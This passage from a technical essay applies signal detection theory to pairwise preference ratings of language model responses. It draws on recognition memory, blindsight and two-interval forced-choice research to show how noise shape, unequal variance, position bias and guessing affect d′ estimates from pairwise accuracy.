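A pairwise choice depends only on which response has more evidence, so it can provide information about the difference in evidence but not about each response's evidence separately. Yellott shows that two models that each have independent noise of the same shape on every item make identical pairwise predictions whenever their difference distributions match, apart from a change of unit. The Bradley-Terry model requires the difference to be logistic, but it doesn't require the noise on each response to be Gumbel.

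The simplest alternative is Gumbel noise reflected left to right, so that the long tail is on the low side. Reflecting both noises only reverses the sign of their difference, which has a symmetric logistic distribution, so the choice probabilities stay the same. For example, suppose a rater judges each response by its worst flaw. If a correct response has 6 flaws, an incorrect one has 19, and the severities all come from the same distribution, the worst of the 25 flaws is in the incorrect response with probability 19/25, so this rater also picks the correct response in 76% of pairs.

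Hamilton and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from several other kinds of evidence, including exponential evidence, in which a response's average evidence is proportional to e raised to its score. Taking the logarithm of exponential evidence gives reflected Gumbel evidence. Yellott also cites an example, constructed by the mathematician Laha, that is neither Gumbel nor reflected Gumbel but still gives a logistic difference. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott thinks nobody would base a theory of choice on it.

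The normal distribution is an exception because, by a theorem Cramér proved in 1936, if the difference between two independent quantities is exactly normal, both quantities must be normal. The theorem has limited practical use because real datasets can rarely distinguish a normal difference from a logistic one. It also requires independence, which fails if some fluctuation raises or lowers the evidence from both responses equally. Such a fluctuation cancels out of the difference, so we can't infer its size or shape from pairwise choices.

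Machine learning papers sometimes overlook the distinction between the noise in each response's score and the noise in the difference between two scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that learns a distribution of quality for each response. The main text describes the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which each distribution is a Gumbel of fixed shape. The proof in the appendix assumes only that the score difference is logistic, which is the weaker and correct requirement.

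Asking raters to choose the best of three responses would help identify the noise distribution. Yellott proves that the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance of picking a response is proportional to e raised to its score, extends from pairs to triples only with Gumbel noise. Suppose a rater sees one correct response and two incorrect ones. The rater who goes by the strongest sign picks the correct response with probability 19/(19 + 6 + 6), or 61%. The rater who goes by the worst flaw picks it 66% of the time, and a rater with normally distributed evidence and the same pairwise accuracy picks it 63% of the time. Telling 61% from 66% would take roughly 1,000 triples, which a large labelling project could collect.

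Yellott also explains that, among models with independent noise of the same shape, only Gumbel noise guarantees that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is copied the same number of times. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then several identical copies of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. In the example with signs of quality, doubling both responses changes the count from 19 against 6 to 38 against 12, and the probability is still 0.76.

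### Equal accuracy, different false-approval rates

The shape of the noise matters as soon as someone uses pairwise accuracy to predict single-response judgements. Suppose the evidence is Gumbel and a rater approves any response whose evidence exceeds a criterion c. With the incorrect response's score set to zero, the chance of rejecting an incorrect response is

1 − F = exp(−e⁻ᶜ).

For a correct response, the whole distribution moves up by Δr, so the chance of rejection is

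1 − H = exp(−e^(Δr) · e⁻ᶜ).

The exponent is e^(Δr) times as large as before, which means that

1 − H = (1 − F)^exp(Δr).

At a pairwise accuracy of 0.76, exp(Δr) is 0.76/0.24, or 3.17. If the rater approves 90% of correct responses, 1 − H is 0.10. Then 1 − F is 0.10^(1/3.17), or 0.48, so the rater approves about 52% of incorrect responses. With normal evidence, the same pairwise accuracy and hit rate give 61%.

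Reflected Gumbel evidence gives a different equation, F = H^exp(Δr), and a false-approval rate of 72%. The next table adds a strict rater who approves 10% of incorrect responses. Every rater in the table picks the correct response in 76% of pairs.

| Evidence from each response | F when H = 90% | H when F = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (strongest sign) | 52% | 28% |
| Normal | 61% | 39% |
| Reflected Gumbel (worst flaw) | 72% | 48% |

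Gumbel evidence favours the lenient rater and reflected Gumbel evidence favours the strict one. The normal prediction falls between them in both columns. Because both Gumbel versions produce the same pairwise choices, the lenient rater could approve either 52% or 72% of incorrect responses even if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

If a developer used a strict rater to filter 1,000 responses, 200 of them correct, the rater would approve 80 incorrect responses under all three evidence distributions. It would also approve about 57 correct responses with Gumbel evidence, 78 with normal evidence and 97 with reflected Gumbel evidence. Correct responses would then make up 42%, 49% and 55% of the approved set, respectively.

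The difference can also mislead someone who compares the two tasks. For a rater with Gumbel evidence, the single-response formula z(H) − z(F) gives a d′ of 1.24 if the rater is lenient and 0.71 if the rater is strict, while the pairwise formula gives 1.00 in both cases. A researcher might conclude that the rater judges single responses better or worse than pairs, when the evidence is the same and only the assumption of normality is wrong.

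Psychologists who study memory have begun to consider extreme-value noise. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* proposes a model based on the distribution of minima, the reflected Gumbel. It argues that the normal assumption is dominant more because of historical convenience than theoretical need. Testing whether raters of language model responses are closer to a normal or an extreme-value model requires graded ratings, single-response approvals or choices among three or more responses.

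Even after the noise is specified, a gap alone doesn't predict H or F, because it contains no criterion. Cattelan points out that two judges can make identical pairwise choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* explains that when a reward model's scores reflect only relative preference, it is hard to set a trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. Its method supplies a reference point by labeling some of the training data as good, normal or bad.

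### What a trained reward model's gap estimates

So far we have treated the preference probability as known. A trained reward model's gap gives only an estimate of it, based on labels that usually come from many raters and prompts. The pair in question may not be in the training data, and the estimate also depends on other pairs. A gap of 1.15 predicts that about 76% of labels from a similar source would favour the higher-scoring response. It doesn't measure how well any one rater can tell the two apart.

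The win rate predicted from a reward gap can be wrong. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) reports that an existing reward model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected in about 25% of the pairs it was trained on. Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the labels. If raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, a perfect model of their preferences would still disagree with a quarter of the labels. So the 25% figure doesn't show how accurate the gaps are. A better check is to collect new labels, group the pairs by gap, and see whether the higher-scoring response wins about 76% of the time when the gap is near 1.15.

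Even a well-calibrated gap reflects preference, which may differ from correctness. To measure how well the reward model identifies correct responses, a researcher should find the share of pairs in which it scores the correct response higher, then convert that share into d′ in the usual way. This calculation doesn't use the sizes of the gaps.

Averaging gaps before converting them introduces a further error. Suppose the correct response scores 2.31 higher than the incorrect one in half of a set of pairs, and the two scores are equal in the other half. The average gap is 1.15, which converts to a d′ of 1.00. But the expected accuracy is 91% in the first half and 50% in the second, or 70% overall, which gives a d′ of only 0.76. A researcher who wants one figure for the whole set should convert each gap into a probability, average the probabilities and then calculate d′. Gaps must be negative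 for pairs in which the correct response scores lower, so that their probabilities fall below 0.5.

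## Word recognition tests, where the two kinds of evidence vary unequally

Case V assumes that the evidence from correct responses varies as much as the evidence from incorrect ones. Psychologists have tested this assumption extensively in recognition memory experiments, where people study a list of words and later try to tell the studied words from new ones. A studied word corresponds to a correct response and a new word to an incorrect one. *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (Jang, Wixted and Huber, 2009) tested the same people on single words and on pairs from one list, so its data can show whether the conversion still works when the assumption fails.

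### One list, two tests

Thirty-four undergraduates studied 280 words, each shown for five seconds. The test mixed two kinds of trial in random order. On 140 trials, participants saw a single word, which came from the studied list half the time, and pressed one of six keys from "certain no" to "certain yes". On the other 140, they saw a studied word beside a new one and pressed one of six keys from "certain left" to "certain right". Jang and colleagues randomly assigned words to the two kinds of trial, so memory for the words should have been equally good in both. They excluded one participant who had used too few of the keys, which left 4,620 trials of each kind.

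Six keys give five cutoffs between yes and no. A researcher can count only "certain yes" as a yes, or count both "certain yes" and "probably yes", and so on. Each cutoff gives one point on the ROC curve.

The curve can reveal unequal variance. Let Δ be the distance between the mean evidence for studied and for new words, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations for studied and new words. With the mean for new words set to 0, a cutoff at c gives

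z(F) = −c/σ₀ and z(H) = (Δ − c)/σ₁.

Eliminating c gives

z(H) = Δ/σ₁ + (σ₀/σ₁) · z(F).

If the evidence is normally distributed, plotting z(H) against z(F) therefore gives a straight line with slope s = σ₀/σ₁. The slope is 1 when the variances are equal. For the pooled single-word judgements it was 0.72, so the standard deviation for studied words was 1/0.72 ≈ 1.39 times that for new words.

The unequal-variance model fitted the pooled data well and gave an acceptable fit for 94% of individual participants, compared with 61% for the equal-variance model.

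Other experiments have found similar slopes. *Stop using d′ and start using da* (Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein) reports an average slope of about 0.8 in recognition memory, with individual slopes ranging from 0.5 to above 1. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a faint visual target was present. The standard deviation of the evidence was about 1.5 times as large when the target was present as when it was absent.

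One explanation for the memory result is that studying adds a different amount of familiarity to each word, perhaps because attention drifts. If these amounts are independent of the familiarity a word already had, the variances add. In Jang and colleagues' data, the added amounts would need a standard deviation of √(1.39² − 1), or about 0.97, nearly as large as the standard deviation for new words. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, call this the encoding variability hypothesis and note that no psychological explanation for the unequal variance had yet been verified.

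### What √2 · z(p) measures when variances differ

The derivation for pairs needs only one change from the equal-variance case. The evidence difference still has a mean of Δ, but its variance is now σ₁² + σ₀², so

p = Φ(Δ/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)).

Applying the usual conversion to this p gives

√2 · z(p) = Δ/√((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2).

The divisor on the right is the root mean square of the two standard deviations. The distance between the means, measured in this unit, is called d_a, and it equals d′ when the two standard deviations are the same. The usual conversion therefore gives d_a, even if the researcher doesn't know either standard deviation.

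Jang and colleagues' results can be used to check this. Their single-word fit put the two means 1.08 new-word standard deviations apart, but the paper's conversion formula takes a distance in standard deviations of the studied words. The paper gives the studied-word standard deviation as 1/s, which makes the new-word standard deviation the unit of the fit. The data support this reading. If 1.08 were in studied-word units, participants should have been right in 81% of pairs, well above what they achieved.

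With σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 1.39, the evidence difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.93) = 1.71. The predicted accuracy is Φ(1.08/1.71) = Φ(0.63), or about 0.74, and participants averaged 0.73. The corresponding d_a is 0.89. Jang and colleagues scored the pairs by position, which multiplies the result by √2. On that scale the single-word fit predicts 1.26, and the pairwise data gave 1.25.

### A d′ that moves with the criterion

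A researcher who had only yes-or-no answers to single words would usually not get 0.89. For an observer who matches the fitted model, the standard formula gives

z(H) − z(F) = 0.78 + 0.28c,

with the criterion c in standard deviations above the mean for new words. The next table shows the result for four criteria.

| Criterion | H | F | z(H) − z(F) | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
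| 0.5 | 66% | 31% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 16% | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 7% | 1.20 | 0.89 |

With memory unchanged, d′ is about 50% higher under the strictest criterion than under the most lenient. Someone who told raters to be more careful before approving a response could see a similar rise in d′ and wrongly conclude that the raters had become better at spotting errors.

If the slope is known, d_a can be calculated from any row with a formula that Levi and colleagues give:

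d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s · z(F)).

They simulated thousands of memory experiments to measure how often d′ and d_a would produce a false difference between conditions. Each experiment compared two conditions with identical evidence but different criteria, so a sound measure should have differed significantly only about 5% of the time. With a slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d′ produced a false difference in nearly every experiment. The rate for d_a, calculated with each participant's own slope, stayed close to 5% as long as the evidence was normally distributed. Collecting more data increased the error rate for d′, because larger experiments detect the spurious difference more reliably.

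In the 11 visual datasets, Miyoshi and colleagues found an average d′ of 1.85, which was 29% higher than the average d_a of 1.43 from confidence ratings. The gap was larger for observers with stricter criteria, as the unequal-variance model predicts. Some of the gap may instead come from the confidence ratings, which often carry less information about accuracy than signal detection theory predicts. This lowers d_a but not d′.

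Unequal variance can even reverse a comparison between two people. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example based on real memory data. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 studied objects but also says he has seen 500 of 1,000 new ones, for a d′ of 1.28. John recognises 800 studied objects and wrongly accepts 150 new ones, for a d′ of 1.88. But when each has to pick the studied object from a pair, Tim is right 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%. Tim has the better memory but a very lenient criterion. If he answered more strictly, he would recognise 850 studied objects and accept only 100 new ones, and his d′ would be 2.32. Brady and colleagues recommend pairwise choices as the default test for anyone who only wants to know who remembers more.

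The dependence on the criterion also complicates the √2 rule for comparing the two tasks. For the observer in the table, the uncorrected pairwise value is 1.62 times the single-item d′ with a criterion of 0 and 1.05 times with a criterion of 1.5, whereas the rule gives 1.41 for every criterion.

Langley tested the rule in three experiments, under conditions that earlier research suggested were ideal for the equal-variance model. The rule failed in all three, and Langley concluded that d′ is unsuitable for comparing recognition across the two formats. The rule had held in earlier work on detection, where observers report whether a signal is present, but it had sometimes failed when they had to distinguish two kinds of stimuli. Unequal variance can make the rule fail even if people use the same evidence in both tasks.

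Researchers have still compared d′ across formats. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases* calculated d′ from pairwise accuracy and from yes/no answers, and reported that both younger and older adults did significantly better on the pairwise test. Without the slope of the yes/no curve, it is hard to know how much of that difference came from the participants' criteria.

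### The dispute over what the slope means

Psychologists agree that recognition curves usually have slopes below 1, but they disagree about the cause. In *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002) applied several models to yes/no and forced-choice memory tests. They concluded that the traditional signal detection model distorted estimates of accuracy and that two-factor models were needed. Under those models, memory was equally accurate in both tests.

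One such model, the dual-process model, assumes that people recollect some studied words outright and judge all the others by familiarity, which is normally distributed with equal variance. Jang and colleagues recount that Kroll and colleagues found this model correctly predicted pairwise accuracy from yes/no answers, while the equal-variance model did less well.

Smith and Duncan replied in 2004 that the comparison had mostly been with the equal-variance model, when the unequal-variance model was the more serious alternative. They also argued that predicting the percentage correct is too easy a test, because many combinations of parameters lead to the same percentage.

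Jang and colleagues' pooled fits illustrate the second point. In their dual-process fit, participants recollected 27% of studied words and had a familiarity d′ of 0.50 for the rest. This predicts a pairwise accuracy of 0.27 + 0.73 × Φ(0.50/√2), or 0.74, the same as the unequal-variance model. They also fitted a mixture model, in which participants pay full attention to only some of the words. In that fit, 58% of studied words had a d′ of 1.77 and the rest had a d′ of 0.05, which predicts an accuracy of 0.73. The observed accuracy was 0.73, too close to all three predictions to distinguish between these accounts of memory.

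Smith and Duncan proposed a stricter test, in which they fitted each model separately to the yes/no and pairwise data, then used each participant's yes/no parameters to predict their pairwise parameters. The unequal-variance model's predictions accounted for 66% of the variation between participants. The dual-process model's predictions accounted for 31% of the variation in familiarity and less than 1% of the variation in recollection, so Smith and Duncan rejected that model.

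Jang and colleagues agreed with the conclusion but argued that the method favours simple models whether or not they are true. The unequal-variance model describes pairwise choices with one parameter, while the dual-process model needs two. Pairwise curves barely constrain those two parameters, so a higher estimate of one can offset a lower estimate of the other. Both estimates are then unreliable and correlate poorly with any other measure.

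To support this argument, they first repeated Smith and Duncan's test on their own data. The equal-variance model scored highest, even though they knew it fitted single-word judgements badly. They then simulated participants whose memory followed the dual-process model. In the same test, the unequal-variance model's predictions still accounted for 81% of the variation, compared with 49% and 17% for the two parts of the dual-process model.

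Jang and colleagues instead fitted each model to both tests at once, required its parameters to obey the theoretical conversion between tasks, and penalised models with more parameters. In simulations, this method correctly identified the model that had generated the data. On real data, it ranked the unequal-variance model first in both their own experiment and Smith and Duncan's. But among individual participants, the unequal-variance model was the best of the four for 65% in Smith and Duncan's experiment and only 40% in Jang and colleagues'. The equal-variance model was best for 24% of Jang and colleagues' participants.

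Dobbins, who also worked on the 2002 study, has since challenged this result in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry* (2023). Dobbins used parameters from yes/no tests to predict how well people would pick the new item out of three. If a low slope means that studied items give noisier evidence, people with lower slopes should do worse, because a studied item will more often seem unfamiliar. If it means that people recollect more of the studied items, those with lower slopes should do better, because they can rule those items out. Two experiments supported the second, dual-process prediction.

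Skewed evidence could also lower the slope. The rater who judges each response by its worst flaw has reflected Gumbel evidence, which gives a slope of about 0.7 at a pairwise accuracy of 76%. A low slope is good reason to doubt Case V, but it doesn't establish that the evidence is normal with unequal variances.

On all of these accounts, pairwise accuracy still equals the area under the single-item curve, and √2 · z(p) still ranks raters in the same order as p. The dispute affects only whether √2 · z(p) can be read as a distance between two normal distributions.

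### Blindsight in monkeys

Comparing yes/no and forced-choice sensitivity can still be informative when the variances differ. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, say they can't see an object in part of their visual field, yet point to it correctly when made to guess. They may see poorly and be reluctant to say "yes" unless they are sure. Testing this explanation requires comparing their sensitivity in the two tasks in a way that doesn't depend on their criterion for saying "yes".

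Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, made this comparison with two macaques whose primary visual cortex had been removed on one side. In the forced-choice task, a spot of light appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, the spot appeared on only some trials, and the monkey had to look at it if it appeared and keep its gaze still if it didn't. In the affected part of the visual field, the monkeys chose the right place on 94% and 92% of forced-choice trials, but looked at the spot on only 51% and 58% of the yes/no trials in which it appeared.

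A strict criterion could also produce these percentages, so Yoshida and Isa varied how often the spot appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to respond. They drew an ROC curve from the resulting hit and false-alarm rates. The yes/no curve for the affected field was asymmetric, so they used d_a instead of d′. They divided the forced-choice sensitivity by √2 to put it on the same scale.

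Both monkeys were still significantly more sensitive in the forced-choice task. Their yes/no sensitivity was above zero, but lower than their forced choices implied. The yes/no task had its own difficulty, because the monkey had to watch two places for a spot that might not appear. If that had caused the gap, it should also have produced one for faint spots in the healthy part of the visual field, but there the two tasks showed no significant difference. The size of the effect in other monkeys is uncertain because only two were tested, but neither the criterion nor unequal variance is a likely explanation for the gap.

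### Checking a rater for unequal variance

For language model responses, the evidence could vary more among incorrect responses, if some errors are obvious and others subtle, or among correct ones, if some are easy to verify and others look doubtful. The following table illustrates these possibilities with three raters who all pick the correct response in 74% of pairs. In the first and last rows, one standard deviation is 1.39 times the other, as in the word experiment.

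| More variable evidence | F when H = 90% | H when F = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 76% | 44% |
| Neither | 65% | 35% |
| Incorrect responses | 56% | 24% |

A strict filter would keep nearly twice as many correct responses with the first rater as with the last. Pairwise labels can't distinguish the raters, because p depends only on Δ/√(σ₁² + σ₀²), and many combinations of distance and spread give the same value.

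Adding confidence ratings to the pairwise choices doesn't help detect unequal variances. The variance of the evidence difference is σ₁² + σ₀² whether the better response comes first or second, so the ROC curve for pairs is symmetric even if the curve for single responses is not. In Jang and colleagues' pairwise data, the slope was 1.03, and the equal-variance model fitted 94% of participants, although it had failed for many of them on single words.

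The test therefore requires single judgements with graded confidence, on a set of both correct and incorrect responses. The analyst calculates H and F at each cutoff, plots z(H) against z(F) and estimates the slope. In the table of criteria above, moving from a criterion of 1.5 to 0.5 raises z(F) by 1.00 and z(H) by 0.72, so the slope is 0.72. A slope below 1 suggests that the evidence varies more for correct responses than for incorrect ones, and a slope above 1 suggests the reverse. Wen and colleagues collected five-level confidence ratings, which would provide four cutoffs.

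A few dozen judgements per rater are unlikely to be enough to rule out equal variance. Each participant in the word experiment judged 140 single words, and that was too few for most of them. Pooling raters gives a more precise slope, but it can distort the curve if raters use the confidence scale differently. This seems to have mattered little in the word experiment, since the pooled slope was 0.72 and the individual fits to both tests averaged 0.74.

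If nobody collected confidence ratings, response times may be a substitute. Miyoshi and colleagues treated faster answers as more confident ones and estimated an average standard deviation ratio of 1.43, against 1.52 from confidence ratings. Across the two methods, the average correlation was 0.88 for each person's d_a but only 0.45 for the ratio. Their observers were judging brief visual displays. A rater's time on a language model response also depends on its length, so an analyst would first need to check that faster approvals are more often correct.

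## Two-interval vision experiments, where position and guessing affect the choice

Pairwise accuracy is still linked to the area under the ROC curve when the variances are unequal, but only if the rater always picks the response with more evidence. A rater might instead favor whichever response comes first, or guess when the two seem about equally good. Vision researchers have looked for both habits in two-interval forced choice, where an observer sees two brief displays, one after the other, and says which one contained a faint signal.

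### Is the two-interval task unbiased?

Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested four common claims about this task. Two are that observers have no preference for either interval and that the structure of the task doesn't itself change their sensitivity. The other two concern the √2 advantage that the difference model predicts for two-interval choices over yes/no judgements.

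Yeshurun and colleagues reanalysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and then ran their own, in which observers did an ordinary two-interval task and a version with the same timing that asked for a separate yes/no answer for each interval. They found little evidence that two-interval choices are unbiased or that the task leaves sensitivity unchanged. In their own experiment, they also rejected both claims about the √2 advantage.

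The advantage could be missing because observers don't compare the intervals. *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks* (Pritchett and Murray, 2015) describes four rules that an observer might follow. The table below applies them to a rater with a d′ of 1 and no preference for either position. When a rule has the rater judge a response alone, the criterion is neutral.

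| Rule | Pairwise accuracy | √2 · z(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the response with more evidence (difference model) | 76% | 1.00 |
| Do the same, but guess if the evidence differs by less than 1 | 71% | 0.79 |
| Judge each response alone and guess if both get the same verdict | 69% | 0.71 |
| Judge only one of the two responses | 69% | 0.71 |

A rater who judges each response separately picks correctly after approving the correct response and rejecting the incorrect one. When both verdicts match, the rater guesses and is right half the time. The rater's overall accuracy is therefore (1 + H − F)/2, where H and F are the rates of approving correct and incorrect responses. This equals the rater's accuracy on single responses when half of those responses are correct, so seeing a pair gives no advantage. The usual conversion would then understate d′ by a factor of √2.

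Yeshurun and colleagues' result doesn't establish that observers follow this rule. Pritchett and Murray point out that different tasks make different demands on attention and memory, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. An observer comparing two intervals must remember the first while watching the second, unlike an observer who has already answered for the first. This extra demand could make the evidence poorer in the comparison task and so hide a real √2 advantage.

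### Correcting for a preference for one position

The difference model can accommodate a constant position bias. Suppose a rater treats the first response as if it had b more units of evidence than it does, on the same scale as d′. The correct response then has an average lead of d′ + b when it comes first and d′ − b when it comes second. The difference still has a standard deviation of √2, so the accuracies in the two orders are

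p₁ = Φ((d′ + b)/√2) and p₂ = Φ((d′ − b)/√2).

Adding z(p₁) and z(p₂) cancels the bias, which gives

d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)]/√2.

Subtracting them instead gives the size of the bias, b = [z(p₁) − z(p₂)]/√2.

The formula gives the same d′ as scoring the choices by position, with p₂ as the hit rate and 1 − p₁ as the false-alarm rate, and dividing the difference between their z-scores by √2.

Suppose a rater picks the better response 90% of the time when it comes first and 62% of the time when it comes second. With equal numbers of pairs in each order, the pooled accuracy is 76%, which converts to a d′ of 1.00. Correcting for the order bias gives a d′ of (1.28 + 0.31)/√2, or 1.12, and a bias b of 0.69. Without the bias, this rater would be right in about 79% of pairs.

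All the raters in the next table have a pooled accuracy of 76%, so the usual conversion gives 1.00 for each of them.

| p₁ | p₂ | Bias, b | Corrected d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 76% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80.3% | 71.7% | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 62% | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 96% | 56% | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| 99% | 53% | 1.59 | 1.70 |

The gap in the second row is 8.6 percentage points, the same size as a position effect in model judges that the next section covers. Correcting for it changes d′ by only about 0.01. The correction becomes large only when one accuracy approaches 100%, where a few choices can change z considerably and the result depends heavily on the normality assumption.

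When the two orders are equally common, pooling can only lower the estimate of d′, but when one order is more common, pooling can also raise it. If the better response came first in 80% of pairs, the rater with accuracies of 90% and 62% would be right 84% of the time, and the usual conversion would give a d′ of 1.43. If it came first in only 20% of pairs, the rater would be right 68% of the time, for a d′ of 0.65. The corrected formula gives 1.12 in both cases.

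Measuring accuracy in only one order can be even more misleading. Lesmes and colleagues explain that accuracy in the favoured interval overstates how well an observer can detect the signal, and stays above 50% even when d′ is 0. A rater with a b of 0.69 who can't tell the responses apart would be right in 69% of pairs when the better response comes first and 31% when it comes second.

The standard error of the corrected d′ is

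√(½ · [p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁φ(z(p₁))²) + p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂φ(z(p₂))²)]),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs in each order. For accuracies of 90% and 62% with 50 pairs in each order, it is 0.21. The correction of 0.12 is smaller than this, so in a test of 100 pairs even a strong position bias matters less than sampling error.

The formula also assumes that the rater compares the two responses. A rater who reads only the first response and picks it if it seems good enough could produce the same 90% and 62%. Then 90% is the hit rate and 38% is the false-approval rate, so d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.38), or 1.59.

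### Guessing inside an indecision zone

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) offers another explanation for order effects. The model makes the same assumptions about the evidence as Case V, but adds an indecision zone, a range of evidence differences within which observers can't tell which stimulus is stronger. If the task forces them to choose, they guess, and their guesses may favour one position.

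One criticism of the standard theory is that it treats indecision inconsistently. For forced choice, it assumes that observers can always tell which stimulus gave more evidence. But when observers judge whether two stimuli are the same or different, it assumes that slightly different stimuli look the same. Researchers also routinely tell participants in forced-choice experiments to guess when unsure, which would be unnecessary if participants were never undecided.

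The indecision model can reproduce the accuracies of 90% and 62% with a different d′. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1.34 and is undecided whenever the evidence from the two responses differs by less than 1.13. In either order, this rater clearly prefers the better response in 56% of pairs, clearly prefers the worse one in 4%, and is undecided in 40%. If the rater guesses when undecided and picks the first response in 85% of those guesses, the rater is right in 56% + 34% = 90% of pairs when the better response comes first, and in 56% + 6% = 62% when it comes second.

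Other combinations fit these two accuracies just as well. The table below assumes that the indecision zone is centred on zero.

| Guesses that favour the first response | Undecided pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 1.12 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.22 |
| 85% | 40% | 1.34 |
| 80% | 47% | 1.80 |

If every guess goes to the first response, the rater behaves exactly like one with a constant position bias, and both models give a d′ of 1.12. If some guesses go to the second response, the rater must be undecided more often to produce the same 28-point gap. Guessing then accounts for more of the correct choices and more of the errors. Because few errors are left to attribute to misleading evidence, the model gives a higher d′.

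This problem can arise without an order effect. If the rater with a d′ of 1.34 split their guesses evenly between the two positions, accuracy would be 76% in both orders, and both the usual conversion and the position correction would give a d′ of 1.00. A rater with the same evidence who always picked the response with more of it would be right in 83% of pairs. The guessing rater's pairwise accuracy would therefore be about seven percentage points below the area under their single-response ROC curve.

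García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's earlier paper *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalysed published experiments and found strong, widespread order effects. It reports that a constant-bias model and an indecision model fit forced-choice data equally well, with or without an order effect, but give meaningfully different estimates of sensitivity.

### Letting observers say "undecided"

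Forced choices provide only two proportions, p₁ and p₂. The constant-bias model has two unknowns, d′ and b, so it can fit any pair of accuracies exactly. The indecision model has four unknowns (d′, the two edges of the zone, and the share of guesses that go to the first response), so many combinations can give the same accuracies.

If the rater can answer "first", "second" or "undecided", there are two independent proportions for each order, or four in total. The rater no longer has to guess, so the guessing share drops out and only three unknowns remain. The sensitivity is then

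d′ = [z(f₁) − z(f₂)]/√2,

where f₁ is the share of "first" answers when the better response comes first and f₂ is their share when it comes second. In the example, f₁ is 56% and f₂ is 4%, so d′ is (0.15 + 1.75)/√2, or 1.34. The formula works even if the zone is off centre. A researcher can repeat the calculation with "first" and "undecided" answers combined, and a clearly different result would count against the model.

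Using "undecided" answers to infer how often the rater guesses under forced choice requires the rater to be undecided equally often in both formats. The formula itself doesn't require this, because the edge of the zone cancels out. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana assume that the rater's judgement comes before the response and doesn't depend on the answers offered. But some raters may say "undecided" to avoid effort even when they have a slight preference, which would inflate the estimate of guessing.

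García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of parameters, with 40 trials at each of 11 signal levels in each order. For the same number of trials, the three-answer format gave more accurate estimates than forced choice, which was especially poor at locating the edges of the indecision zone. The simulated observers all had an indecision zone, so these results show what the format can recover if the model is true, but they aren't evidence that people behave as the model assumes.

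Their reanalysis of real experiments is more informative about people. In one experiment, two observers compared the lengths of a vertical and a horizontal line, with 100 trials for each vertical length in each position. Vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones of the same length. When the observers could say "undecided", the indecision model fitted very badly unless it allowed for this illusion. When they had to choose, it fitted almost equally well with or without the illusion, because guesses that favoured the vertical line could explain the same choices. A model without indecision still had to include the illusion.

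Preference labels could have the same ambiguity. A rater may choose longer responses because they seem better, or choose them only when undecided. Forced choices may not distinguish these explanations, even though the two imply different judgments of a single long response by that rater.

*The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010), also by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, provides some direct evidence that guessing causes order effects. It describes a detection experiment that recorded which answers were guesses, and the order effect disappeared once they separated out the guesses. But in the 2017 reanalysis of a contrast detection experiment, two of the three observers showed order effects in opposite directions even though they could say "undecided". Their indecision zones were off centre, which is a form of constant bias. Guessing and constant bias can therefore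 both cause order effects in the same observer.

Other researchers still treat two-interval choice as free of bias. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, which tests whether people can respond to a small misalignment they don't consciously see, makes this assumption but cites Yeshurun and colleagues as contrary evidence. It also acknowledges that participants may choose an interval at random when the evidence is too weak to meet some criterion. This is close to the indecision account, although the study suggests that participants might do this to save effort.

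### Estimating the evidence on each trial

Pritchett and Murray tested the decision rules without comparing different tasks. They showed observers images covered in random pixel noise and recorded which brightness fluctuations influenced their choices. Thousands of trials yield a classification image, which estimates how much weight the observer gives each part of the display. The sum of a new image's pixel values, each multiplied by its weight, estimates the evidence the observer got from that image.

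Each trial therefore has one estimate for each image. Pritchett and Murray plotted the two estimates against each other and calculated how often the observer gave each answer at every point. If the observer compares the images, a diagonal line should separate the two answers. If the observer judges each image alone, the plot should divide into four quadrants, with guessing in two of them. If the observer uses only one image, the dividing line should be vertical or horizontal. An indecision zone should appear as a diagonal band of guesses.

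The estimates are imperfect because the observer's internal noise doesn't appear in the image and the weights contain some error. Pritchett and Murray show that both problems blur the boundaries on the plot. They also show that their method for estimating the weights works under all four rules, so it doesn't assume the difference model.

In experiment 1, three observers each completed 9,900 trials. They saw a black disk and a white disk in random order, each for half a second with a one-second gap between them, and reported which came first. After each answer, a sound indicated whether it was right. For all three observers, a diagonal line separated the answers.

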